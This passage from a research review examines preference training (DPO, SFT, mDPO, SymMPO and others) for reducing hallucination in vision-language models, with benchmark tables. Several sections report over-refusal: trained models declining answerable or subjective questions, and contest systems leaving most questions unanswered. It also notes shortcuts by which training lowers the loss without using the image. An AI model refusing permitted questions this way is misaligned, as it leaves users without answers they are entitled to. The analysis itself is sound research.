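A grader that rejects correct paraphrases puts models that answer more at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues used their two-step grader for test questions from the same sources as the training data, but only string matching for the other datasets. If string matching missed one correct answer in ten on the invented test, the original model's trust score would drop from 0.04 to −0.06 and the selective model's from 0.30 to 0.21. The silent model would stay at 0 and move ahead of the original.

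Each of these errors, in which a correct answer is marked wrong, lowers the total by $1 + \lambda$ points. At $\lambda = 100$, one such mistake in 100 questions cancels the credit for every correct answer. Whitehead and colleagues therefore checked by hand the answers that had received this penalty in their own evaluation. Most were wrong, and removing the unfair penalties changed the scores slightly but not the rankings.

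## Correct answer preferred to hallucinated answer

This pairing trains a model to prefer a reply that the input supports over one that only sounds likely. For the bridge photograph, it ranks "two towers" higher than "three towers", and a description of the cyclist on the deck higher than one that adds a boat.

Models recognize most objects well but also report absent ones that would suit the scene, so the boat is the more typical error. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) measured this with the HalluScope benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered that an object was present for 94.8% of the objects in a set of photographs, and that it was absent for 91.1% of absent objects picked at random. The second figure fell to 54.6% when the absent object suited the scene, such as a chair near a table. When the question assumed that such an object was there ("What is the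 color of the chair?"), the model's answer rejected the assumption only 6.3% of the time.

### What the pair leaves open

Neither reply in the pair is a refusal, so the DPO loss contains no term for refusals. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer "two" a probability of 50%, the hallucinated answer "three" 30%, and "I can't tell" 2%. After training, "two" has 60% and "three" has 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for this pair is about 0.63, whether the probability of "I can't tell" is now 1% or 25%. Training can still make refusals more or less common as a side effect, because the same weights produce every reply.

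Replies that correct a false premise are a borderline case between correct answers and refusals. If a user asks what color the horse is and the picture has no horse, "There is no horse in the picture" is correct but doesn't give a color. A dataset with many such replies on the chosen side trains a model to do something close to abstaining, even if the dataset's builders only wanted to reduce hallucination.

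### Early datasets

Two early datasets, HA-DPO from 2023 and RLHF-V from 2024, started from the model's own faulty replies. GPT-4 made the corrections for HA-DPO, while people rewrote only the faulty passages for RLHF-V.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,400 training examples for RLHF-V and 6,000 for HA-DPO. In its tests on Object HalBench, the share of replies with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 8.5% with RLHF-V, but only from 56.5% to 44.9% with HA-DPO. The two methods started from different models, so the larger drop doesn't prove that RLHF-V's human corrections work better.

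### CHAIR-DPO

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, replaced the human or GPT-4 judge with an object detector. In their method, CHAIR-DPO, the model writes two replies to the same prompt. The detector lists the objects in the image, and a program scores each reply:

$$
\text{CHAIR}_i(y) = \frac{\text{mentions of objects that the image lacks}}{\text{mentions of all objects}}
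$$

The reply with the lower score becomes the chosen one. If the detector finds a person and a bicycle on the bridge, a reply that mentions a person, a bicycle and a boat scores 1/3. A reply that mentions only the person scores 0 and is chosen, although it omits the bicycle. The score also doesn't count errors other than absent objects, such as a wrong number of towers.

Compagnoni and colleagues dropped pairs with equal scores, which removed nearly 90% of the data. This left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for a newer model, LLaVA-MORE-8B. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A smaller $\beta$ ties the model less closely to the reference model.

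| Training | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: objects in the image that the model mentioned | Object HalBench: replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 18.4% | 48.7% | 20.1% |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 16.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 14.7% | 46.6% | 8.6% |

Leaving a doubtful object out of a description is the closest equivalent to abstaining. At the lowest $\beta$, the model mentioned about a tenth fewer of the real objects, while the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell by more than half, so it seems to have left out mostly the right objects. But these tests count mentions of absent objects much as the training score does, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of error. LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on general benchmarks changed little, while LLaVA-MORE-8B lost about two points on science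 questions.

### HalluVL-DPO

HalluVL-DPO, which Khayatan and colleagues introduced in April 2026, targets questions that assume something false. An object detector can check a description, but it doesn't help much with these questions. The team generated 27,400 images with Stable Diffusion, used a second program to check which objects had appeared, and built more than 100,000 queries for each model they trained. Training used 20,000 of the resulting pairs.

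The model being trained writes most of the replies, so they stay close to its usual style. It answers each question once without a hint and once with one. A true hint, such as "there is no boat", produces a chosen reply, and a false hint produces a rejected one. The pair is kept only if a numerical comparison shows that the two replies differ enough in meaning.

For image descriptions, this method introduced a length cue because the chosen descriptions were shorter than the rejected ones. Qwen2-VL-7B's chosen descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185, and training on these pairs alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. Khayatan and colleagues therefore added two kinds of pairs in which the replies were nearly equal in length. In the first, both replies had a hint, one true and one false. For the second, they inserted a hallucinated sentence into a finished description.

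In another type of pair, both replies accept that an object is present, but the rejected one gets a detail wrong, such as the color of a train. These pairs are the clearest examples of a correct answer preferred to a hallucinated one, and training on them also generalized best to other tasks. When Khayatan and colleagues left out one type of pair at a time while keeping the total at 20,000, removing this type lowered results on every benchmark, whereas removing any other type mainly affected tests with similar questions.

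The table compares the models before and after training. CP-Bench is a separate set of 750 questions with true assumptions and 750 with false ones.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | LLaVA-1.5-7B after | Qwen2-VL-7B before | Qwen2-VL-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed a present object | 94.9% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Denied a plausible absent object | 58.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| Did not accept a false assumption (HalluScope) | 5.9% | 83.5% | 58.0% | 80.4% |
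| Did not accept a false assumption (CP-Bench) | 0.5% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Accepted a true assumption (CP-Bench) | 100% | 75.5% | 88.0% | 75.3% |

The last row shows a drawback of the training. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to acknowledge the object in about a quarter of the questions about things that were in the picture. The CP-Bench grader treats "I can't tell" the same as "there is no boat", so the figures don't separate refusals from false denials. A model that refused everything would score 100% in the fourth row and 0% in the fifth. The average of those two rows rose from 50% to 73% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 54% to 69% for Qwen2-VL-7B, so both models became better at telling true assumptions from false ones.

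How often the trained model fails to confirm objects that are present depends on how often the chosen replies say that something is absent. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs in which one reply mentioned an object that the other didn't. Many of the chosen replies denied that an object was there, and the trained model confirmed only 74.7% of present objects. It confirmed 88.4% when trained on 9,000 pairs that differed only in details.

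### Stage-wise training on harder cases

In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, Xu (May 2026) trained a larger model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, in two stages. The first is SFT on a broad mix of object recognition, text reading and ordinary VQA. The second is DPO on about 50,000 to 120,000 harder pairs derived from the first-stage data.

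The harder questions involve spatial relations, partly legible text and false premises. When a question has a false premise, the chosen reply denies or questions it, and the rejected reply accepts it. For other questions, the rejected reply is the chosen one slightly altered to include a plausible error. Xu also gave more weight to long chosen replies and expanded others, so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid errors by saying less.

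Three language models compared the replies of the trained model and the baseline on about 839 test cases:

| Judge | Baseline preferred | Trained model preferred | Judged equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.6% | 37.8% | 26.2% |

The trained model won by 6.2 to 8.2 percentage points. This modest lead measures overall preference, not hallucination. Since training also encouraged fuller replies, the judges may have rewarded the extra detail.

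Xu's examples are more relevant to abstention. When asked how many pages a book has or what the food in a photograph costs, the baseline guessed, while the trained model replied that the picture didn't show it. These examples show that the trained model can abstain, but they are selected cases without a refusal rate, so we can't tell how often it does so or how often it refuses questions it could answer.

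### When training ignores the image

Many pairs contain enough clues in the text for a model to rank the replies without the image. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 multimodal pairs with the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 image questions graded by GPT-4, this model did about as well as the same model trained with the images.

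Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays fixed and the image changes. Let $m_w$ be the original image, $m_l$ a degraded one, $q$ the question and $y_w$ the correct answer. With $h$ again standing for the log-ratio between the trained and reference models, the added loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w \mid m_w, q) - \beta\, h(y_w \mid m_l, q)\big)
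$$

For $m_l$, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a random crop of less than 20% of the original image. They also added a third term, an anchor that pushes the chosen answer's log-ratio above zero. OPA-DPO later used a similar anchor and the same kind of image comparison, but with masked images.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench: replies with a hallucination | Object HalBench: replies with a hallucination | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: objects mentioned |
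|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, none | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

The image comparison accounts for most of the gain. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.3% without the comparison and 34.3% without the anchor. The degraded image must also resemble the original. With an unrelated image instead, the rate was 40.7%, probably because that image was too easy to tell apart from the original.

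The image comparison still doesn't teach the model what to say when the evidence is missing. If a crop shows only the railing, the loss lowers the probability of "two towers", but that probability can move to "three towers" as easily as to "I can't tell".

Like OPA-DPO's version, it also departs from DPO's derivation, because the sum $Z$ over all possible replies differs between the two images and doesn't cancel. Liu, Song and colleagues avoided this in June 2025 with a symmetric version, SymMPO. They paired each image $m$ with a similar image $m'$ from the dataset and prepared a correct reply for each, $y$ and $y'$. Each image should then favor its own reply:

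$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y \mid m, q) - \beta h(y' \mid m, q)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta h(y' \mid m', q) - \beta h(y \mid m', q)\big)
$$

Each comparison now uses a single image, so $Z$ cancels. The symmetry also blocks the text-only shortcut. If training changed the two replies' probabilities in the same way for both images, the brackets would contain some number $d$ and its negative, and the loss could never fall below its value before training, $2 \log 2$ (about 1.39).

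SymMPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss, an anchor, and a small penalty if the two margins differ. Liu, Song and colleagues compared it with DPO and mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, starting from the same 21,400 images and prompts:

| Training | MMHal-Bench: replies with a hallucination | AMBER: accuracy on factual questions | Object HalBench: replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 71.8% | 56.5% |
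| DPO | 49.0% | 71.3% | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 50.0% | 80.6% | 19.9% |
| SymMPO | 42.7% | 82.6% | 19.5% |

The image-based methods did much better on AMBER's questions, but plain DPO did best on Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions. Liu, Song and colleagues suggest this may be because the captions behind their training data lacked fine detail. Plain DPO relied on the same captions, so this can't be the whole explanation. On MMHal-Bench, SymMPO leads DPO by only six of the 96 questions.

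### Easy pairs and lost ability

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in how models learn from these pairs. They sorted held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty and, during training, tracked the rewards that DPO calculates from the log-ratios. Rewards for the easiest pairs rose well above those for the hardest. The model mostly got better at rejecting obvious errors, and its general ability declined.

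Their method uses two existing models to estimate how difficult each pair is. CLIP scores how well each reply matches the image, and LLaVA calculates how probable each reply is. A large gap in favor of the chosen reply marks an easy pair. The method converts the gaps into a factor between 1 and 2, which is higher for easier pairs, and multiplies $\beta$ by it.

These experiments use a base $\beta$ of 0.2, and the $\beta$ for each pair ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. The strength of an update is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen reply's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is 0 and the easiest pairs produce updates twice as strong as the hardest. Their updates become weaker than those of the hardest pairs once $\Delta$ passes about 4.4, and are only about 30% as strong when $\Delta$ is 10. The method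 therefore limits how far easy pairs can move the model, but doesn't give them less weight initially.

The table compares hallucination on AMBER with accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning. The training data had 180,000 pairs.

| Model | GQA: before | GQA: DPO | GQA: DA-DPO | AMBER: before | AMBER: DPO | AMBER: DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
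| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.0% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 45.7% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.6% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 70.4% | 59.0% | 51.8% |

The 17-point drop on GQA in the first row is misleading because Qiu and colleagues tested a DPO model that another team had released, instead of training their own under matching conditions. In the other two rows, DPO lowered the score by 2.1 and 4.6 points, and DA-DPO recovered part or most of the loss. Qiu and colleagues also tried deleting 10%, 25% or 50% of the easy pairs, but this worked less well, and LLaVA-1.5-7B reached at most 56.3% on GQA.

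Training can also give more weight to serious errors, as HD-DPO does in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues. HD-DPO trains on 5,000 images chosen because the model's description changes sharply when noise is added. Plain DPO on 5,000 random images reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.3% to 6.1%, and the full method reduced it to 4.1%. The additions made a larger difference on MMHal-Bench, where plain DPO reduced the hallucination rate from 58% to 51% and the full method reduced it to 41%.

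### Questions the model cannot answer

Training the model to prefer the true name of the bridge's designer risks also teaching it to name someone whenever it gets such a question.

The DPO loss alone gives little direct reason to expect more guessing. If the two replies are "The designer was" followed by different names, the shared opening has the same probability in both and cancels out of the loss. Training then changes which name follows, but doesn't directly reward starting an answer instead of a refusal. SFT terms and anchors help stabilize DPO, but they reward the whole chosen reply, including its opening, so by this reasoning they are the additions most likely to encourage guessing.

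The source of the chosen reply also affects what the model learns. In CHAIR-DPO, the chosen reply is one of the model's own samples, so training mostly favors things the model could already say. A reply written with a human correction or a true hint can include a fact the model couldn't have perceived or recalled, and training then rewards the model for stating that fact without either.

The main results for these methods cover hallucinations, object coverage and general accuracy, but not how often the model refuses when it doesn't know the answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring this, with separate MMHal-Bench scores for questions with false premises. On a scale from 0 to 6, Bunny scored 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The score improved despite the anchor, but this category has only about a dozen questions.

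False premises are also an easier case than missing knowledge. A model that uses the photograph better can notice that there is no horse in it, but it can't learn from the photograph who designed the bridge. A direct test would train one copy of a model on pairs from questions it knows the answers to and another on the same number of pairs from questions it doesn't, then count the refusals and wrong names each copy gives for new bridges whose designers it doesn't know.

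## Refusal preferred to hallucinated answer

When a model can't know the answer, a preference pair can use a refusal as the chosen reply and an invented answer as the rejected one. For the question about the bank behind the photographer, the chosen reply might be "I can't tell, because the bank is outside the frame", and the rejected one "A café." Training on such pairs makes refusals more likely, but doesn't by itself teach the model when to refuse, because refusing is the right response to every question in these pairs.

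### What the loss leaves open

Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 1% and "A café" 20%, and training changes these to 90% and 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.39. A model could reach this loss by learning to notice what lies outside the frame, or by refusing every question. A model that refuses every question would also refuse to count the towers, but this doesn't raise the loss because no pair contains the tower question.

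Refusing everything is probably also easier to learn than detecting missing evidence, which requires checking each image against its question. A refusal and an invented answer usually differ from the first word, so they share no opening that would cancel out of the loss. Most refusals begin with "I can't" or "I'm sorry", while invented answers begin in many ways. The model can therefore lower the loss on all the pairs at once by making those few opening words more likely for every input.

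*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes a related weakness of DPO in models that read microscope slides of tissue. The question alone can make one answer more likely than another, so "the loss can fall without reading the tissue". The paper's remedy, Pair-DPO, adds a second real slide with the opposite finding. For refusals, the equivalent would be to ask the same question about a photograph that does show the far bank, and to prefer the answer to the refusal in that case.

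### Training on MoHoBench-style questions

Zhu, Duan and colleagues tested this pairing on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-2B. The training data combined 5,000 refusal pairs with 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, in which people had corrected hallucinated passages. They compared SFT, DPO, SimPO and ORPO, but reported no SimPO result for InternVL2.5-8B.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, which took about three hours on four graphics processors. Their settings imply batches of 64 examples, or about 156 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was twice as high for SFT as for DPO and 20 times as high for SFT as for SimPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

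The main test had 1,320 unanswerable questions, 330 of each MoHoBench type, about images that were not in the finished benchmark. Language models graded the replies as they do for MoHoBench, with ratings from 1 to 10. The team also measured accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images.

| Model and training | Refused | Rating of reasons | Helpfulness | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
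| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 28.9% | 6.99 | 7.48 | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SFT | 98.9% | 3.10 | 7.04 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO | 83.0% | 6.20 | 6.85 | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SimPO | 99.6% | 5.44 | 5.60 | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ORPO | 97.5% | 3.69 | 6.88 | 47.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, none | 13.1% | 5.10 | 3.97 | 53.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, SFT | 95.7% | 3.32 | 6.97 | 51.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, DPO | 96.9% | 4.88 | 3.72 | 52.6% |
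| InternVL2.5-8B, ORPO | 96.7% | 3.62 | 6.84 | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, none | 14.3% | 6.52 | 5.68 | 42.3% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, SFT | 98.7% | 3.56 | 6.91 | 41.4% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, DPO | 89.5% | 6.75 | 4.69 | 42.2% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, SimPO | 83.0% | 5.14 | 4.59 | 42.3% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, ORPO | 96.9% | 4.27 | 6.74 | 41.1% |

With every method, the model usually refused these questions. But the test contained no answerable questions of the same kind, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The MMMU results show that no model refused everything, since refusing exam questions too would have removed most of its accuracy, and the largest drop was 3.1 points. However, MMMU consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, which look quite different from the open questions in the refusal pairs. A model could therefore keep its MMMU accuracy and still refuse answerable open questions,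 such as how many towers a bridge has.

The models also learned to refuse questions of opinion. After SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempted only about 15 of the 1,320 questions, so it must have refused at least 315 of the 330 subjective ones. One published example asks whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging. The original model discussed the theme at length, but all four trained versions declined to answer. The benchmark counts such refusals as an improvement, although subjective questions rarely call for them.

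#### Did the reasons get worse?

The average rating of Qwen's reasons for refusing fell from 6.99 to 3.10 after SFT, but only to 6.20 after DPO. The three averages cover different questions, because the judges rated reasons only when the model refused. Before training, models mostly refuse questions whose fault is easy to name. In a separate test, five untrained models refused 66.6% of questions with false premises but only 3.5% of subjective ones. Training adds refusals of harder questions, which could lower the average even if the model explained its original refusals as well as before.

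A rough calculation assumes that the trained model still refuses everything the original refused, with reasons of the same quality. For DPO, the added refusals would then need an average rating of about 5.8, which is plausible, so the model may not have become worse at explaining its refusals. For SFT, they would need an average of about 1.5, close to the minimum, so the mix of questions can't plausibly account for the whole drop.

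But the average SFT rating of 3.10 is hard to reconcile with the published replies. The scoring guide reserves 1 to 3 for refusals without a proper explanation, so such refusals would have to be very common. Yet the published SFT replies, one for each type of question, all explain why they refuse. It is also odd that InternVL2.5-8B's helpfulness was 6.97 after SFT but 3.72 after DPO, since it refused about equally often after both. Both discrepancies would be explained if the two ratings had been swapped for SFT and ORPO, though this is only a guess. Until someone checks the replies, the drop to 3.10 is weak evidence about the quality of the reasons given for refusing.

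The sample replies show one side effect of imitation. The models that wrote and polished the chosen refusals had instructions to refer to each question's category, and after SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did the same. One of its replies justifies a refusal with "As per the query category definition of false premises", a definition that a user would not know.

Another example shows that a plausible reason doesn't prove the model used the image. Asked about the purpose of "the item on the table", the original model described a vintage telephone. The SFT version replied that the question was too vague to identify an object, which is clear from the wording alone. The DPO version replied that the item could be a phone or a lamp, which at least refers to what is in the picture.

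#### A second source of images

In a second test, Zhu, Duan and colleagues trained the models only on questions about COCO photographs and tested them on 1,058 questions about 396 HaloQuest images. They report results for DPO, SimPO and ORPO, but not SFT, for this test. The untrained models refused between 9% and 30% of the questions, and the trained ones between 78% and 99.9%. Refusal therefore carried over to new images, including computer-generated ones. The questions came from the same four categories and generation process as the training questions, so the test doesn't show whether refusal carries over to new kinds of question.

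After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 99.9% of the HaloQuest questions, but its MMMU accuracy fell from 50.9% to 17.0%. In the seven other results from this test, MMMU accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so either the model must often have failed to choose an option or the 17.0% is a misprint. Zhu, Duan and colleagues don't comment on the drop. If the figure is correct, a recipe that seemed harmless in the main experiment can cause severe over-refusal, or some other breakdown, when the training images change.

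The results also vary between models. In October 2026, Suresh and colleagues found that SFT and ORPO on MoHoBench questions produced refusal rates of 84% to 95%, while DPO produced rates of 31% to 89%. In the worst case, a third of replies both refused and attempted an answer.

### What the RLHF-V pairs can prevent

Zhu, Duan and colleagues added the RLHF-V pairs to keep the model from refusing too much or too little. Each RLHF-V pair compares a corrected reply with a faulty one and contains no refusal, so how well this can work depends on the loss.

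A pair might prefer an accurate description of the bridge to one that adds a boat. If training on the refusal pairs makes the model refuse this request 90% of the time, and both descriptions become a tenth as probable, then both log-ratios fall by 2.3, the margin stays at 0, and the DPO loss stays at 0.69. The model can even lower the loss while it continues to refuse, by making the accurate description more likely than the faulty one within the remaining 10%. The same is true of SimPO.

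SFT and ORPO, by contrast, directly reward the accurate description, so replacing it with a refusal increases the loss. With these two methods, the RLHF-V data does discourage needless refusals, at least for requests that resemble those in RLHF-V. It might still do little to discourage them for short factual questions in the style of MoHoBench.

Under DPO, the added pairs also reduce hallucination in the answers that the model does give, and half the data no longer pushes the model towards refusal. But the 1:1 ratio is not a balance between answering and refusing. A balanced set would need 5,000 pairs in which a refusal is the rejected reply, and this set has none.

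### Training on unanswerable video questions

Yoon and colleagues trained three video models, Video-LLaVA, VideoChat2 and VLM-RLAIF, on 30,000 unanswerable questions from UVQA and 30,000 answerable ones from Video-ChatGPT. They compared SFT and DPO, using the same learning rate and batch size for both. They tested the models on 300 unanswerable questions from UVQA and 300 answerable ones from ActivityNet-QA, a standard video benchmark. The main MoHoBench test included no answerable questions.

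In the table, overall accuracy counts a refusal as correct only if the question was unanswerable and the model gave the right reason.

| Model and training | Unanswerable questions refused | Correct answers that became refusals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, none | 0% | – | 24% |
| Video-LLaVA, SFT | 66% | 50% | 47% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 59% | 14% | 49% |
| VideoChat2, none | 0% | – | 22% |
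| VideoChat2, SFT | 85% | 25% | 51% |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 71% | 9% | 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF, none | 0% | – | 25% |
| VLM-RLAIF, SFT | 67% | 10% | 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 64% | 8% | 53% |

Models trained with DPO refused somewhat fewer unanswerable questions than those trained with SFT, but they also turned fewer correct answers into refusals. The reported 50% rate of such lost answers for Video-LLaVA after SFT may be wrong. Yoon and colleagues publish an average of 0.66 for this and their two other alignment scores, but the three printed figures average 0.57. A rate of about 23% would match the published average, and SFT would still have turned more of Video-LLaVA's correct answers into refusals than DPO did.

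The published totals imply that VLM-RLAIF's accuracy on the answerable questions was about 50% before training, 48% after SFT and 51% after DPO, so refusals did not replace answers indiscriminately. Since 8% of its earlier correct answers became refusals under DPO, some earlier wrong answers must have become correct. These results are better evidence of selective refusal than those from MoHoBench. But the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets in both training and testing, so differences in style could have helped the models separate them.

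Yoon and colleagues don't specify how they made the rejected replies for DPO. Their scoring rule gives no credit for refusing an answerable question, so a needless refusal could serve as the rejected reply. If the data contains such pairs, they might explain why DPO preserved more answers. But the rule describes replies sampled from the model itself, and the original models rarely refused anything, so sampling can have produced few refusals.

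#### Reasons and types of question

The models also sometimes gave the wrong reason for refusing. After SFT, Video-LLaVA refused 66% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 42% of them, so more than a third of its refusals misstated the problem. After DPO, that share was still more than a quarter. VLM-RLAIF gave a wrong reason less often, in about one in six refusals after SFT and one in seven after DPO.

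A model can give the correct reason for refusing without checking the video. If asked "What color is the rider's horse?", it could simply guess that there is no horse, and it would be right whenever the question came from UVQA, where every such detail is false.

False attributes were harder to spot than false objects or relations. After DPO, VLM-RLAIF refused and gave the right reason for 60% of questions about absent objects, 63% about false relations, and only 42% about false attributes. The training data had 10,000 questions of each type, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. To reject a question about a green train, the model has to find the train and notice that it is red, which takes closer attention than noticing that there is no train.

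#### Human-written questions and cheaper methods

Yoon and colleagues also had people write 100 unanswerable questions about videos from another collection, MSR-VTT. VLM-RLAIF refused 45% of these after SFT and 43% after DPO, compared with 67% and 64% on the UVQA questions. The figures for Video-LLaVA fell by a similar amount, to 43% and 40%. The improvement was about a third smaller than on UVQA, though Yoon and colleagues describe it as slightly smaller. The human-written questions may have been harder, or the models may have relied partly on how GPT-4 Turbo phrases questions.

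Training increased refusals of unanswerable questions much more than an instruction did. Without this training, VLM-RLAIF refused only 6% of them when Yoon and colleagues told it to say if a question couldn't be answered from the video. A much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, refused 7%.

Another method without training worked better. GPT-4 Turbo split each question into simple checks, such as "Is there a horse in the video?", which the video model answered first. This improved on the untrained model but remained well behind training, and it made evaluation six times as expensive. The improvement suggests that the models could already detect some of the false details, and that training partly teaches them to act on what they detect.

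### Medicine, documents and a contest

Applied work often uses refusals or preference pairs, but the refusals don't always address missing evidence. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes mixing a small set of refusals into the training data. If the input is a holiday photograph, another kind of scan or a trivia question, the target reply is a fixed sentence saying that the model specializes in chest X-rays. This teaches the model to reject the wrong kind of input, but not to handle the more dangerous case of withholding a diagnosis that a real X-ray can't support.

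*Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) shows that preference training can remove an unsupported claim without making the model use evidence better. Vu and Balloccu asked models to tell patients with depression from healthy people using written clinical records. Adding brain scans, or only a sentence announcing them, greatly improved some small models' scores, although earlier research gives little reason to think such scans can settle the diagnosis. Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog, did not consistently lower the scores.

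Vu and Balloccu then used preference training to stop Qwen2.5-VL-3B from citing the scans. The model stopped, but its diagnoses became less accurate when it received the scan material. The chosen replies were not refusals, so the experiment is only a related case. Still, it suggests that builders should check a model's decisions as well as its wording after this kind of training.

For documents, *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the problem in a small text-only model that answers from retrieved legal texts. When instructed to refuse if necessary, the model often refused even when the text contained the answer. Without the instruction, it answered 79% of the questions for which it had received the wrong text. The paper proposes DPO to correct both faults. Pairs that rank a refusal above an invented answer can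 correct only the unsupported answers, so correcting the needless refusals requires pairs that rank an answer above a refusal.

*Learning More from Less* (2026), a paper on charts, instead prefers the correct answer to one that would be right for an altered version of the chart, so neither reply is a refusal.

The closest applied example comes from the 2025 KDD Cup, a contest in which systems used retrieved information to answer questions about images. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, as in the trust score. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes pairs that prefer "I don't know" to a hallucinated answer for questions the team's system couldn't reliably answer. These questions were unknown rather than unanswerable, since the label depended on the system's own mistakes. For questions the system could answer, the team added pairs that prefer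 the correct answer to "I don't know", the safeguard missing from the MoHoBench mixture.

The contest also shows that a penalty for wrong answers can push systems to refuse most questions. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by another team, reports that its system left 71.1% of the questions in the first task unanswered, while every other system on the leaderboard left more than 80%. In the manual evaluation, that team's truthfulness score was 52% higher than the runner-up's. Its system may have been able to answer more questions, but some of its rivals probably also refused questions they could have answered.

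## Correct answer preferred to refusal

A model trained to refuse may start to refuse even the tower question, which it used to answer correctly. A pair that prefers "Two" to "I can't tell" directly penalizes this over-refusal. It is the only one of the three pairings that does, because the other two don't have a refusal on the rejected side.

The pair is suited to known questions, where the model has a correct answer to give, but it does nothing to prevent wrong answers. Suppose that after refusal training, the model gives the correct answer, "two", a probability of 30%, "I can't tell" 60% and the wrong answer, "three", 5%. Further training could change these to 40%, 5% and 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for the pair would fall from 0.69 to 0.56, even though the model's most likely answer would now be wrong.

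### The Visual-Idk experiment

Song and colleagues combined this pairing with its opposite. The refusal template is the rejected reply in the roughly 60% of pairs with known questions and the chosen reply in the roughly 40% with unknown ones.

The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 went through two stages of training. The first stage was one pass of SFT over 20,000 questions with their target replies. The second was three passes of DPO, CPO or ORPO over 20,000 preference pairs, at a tenth of the SFT learning rate.

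The tables give percentages of all 3,000 test questions. The Truthful rate is the sum of correct answers and justified refusals. A refusal is justified if the question is labeled unknown, and justified refusals can make up at most 40%. In the first test, the prompt contained only the image and the question.

| Training | 7B: correct | 7B: justified refusals | 7B: Truthful rate | 13B: correct | 13B: justified refusals | 13B: Truthful rate |
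|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 4.3 | 54.2 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 73.5 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 50.2 | 6.7 | 56.9 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 19.0 | 63.9 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 66.2 |

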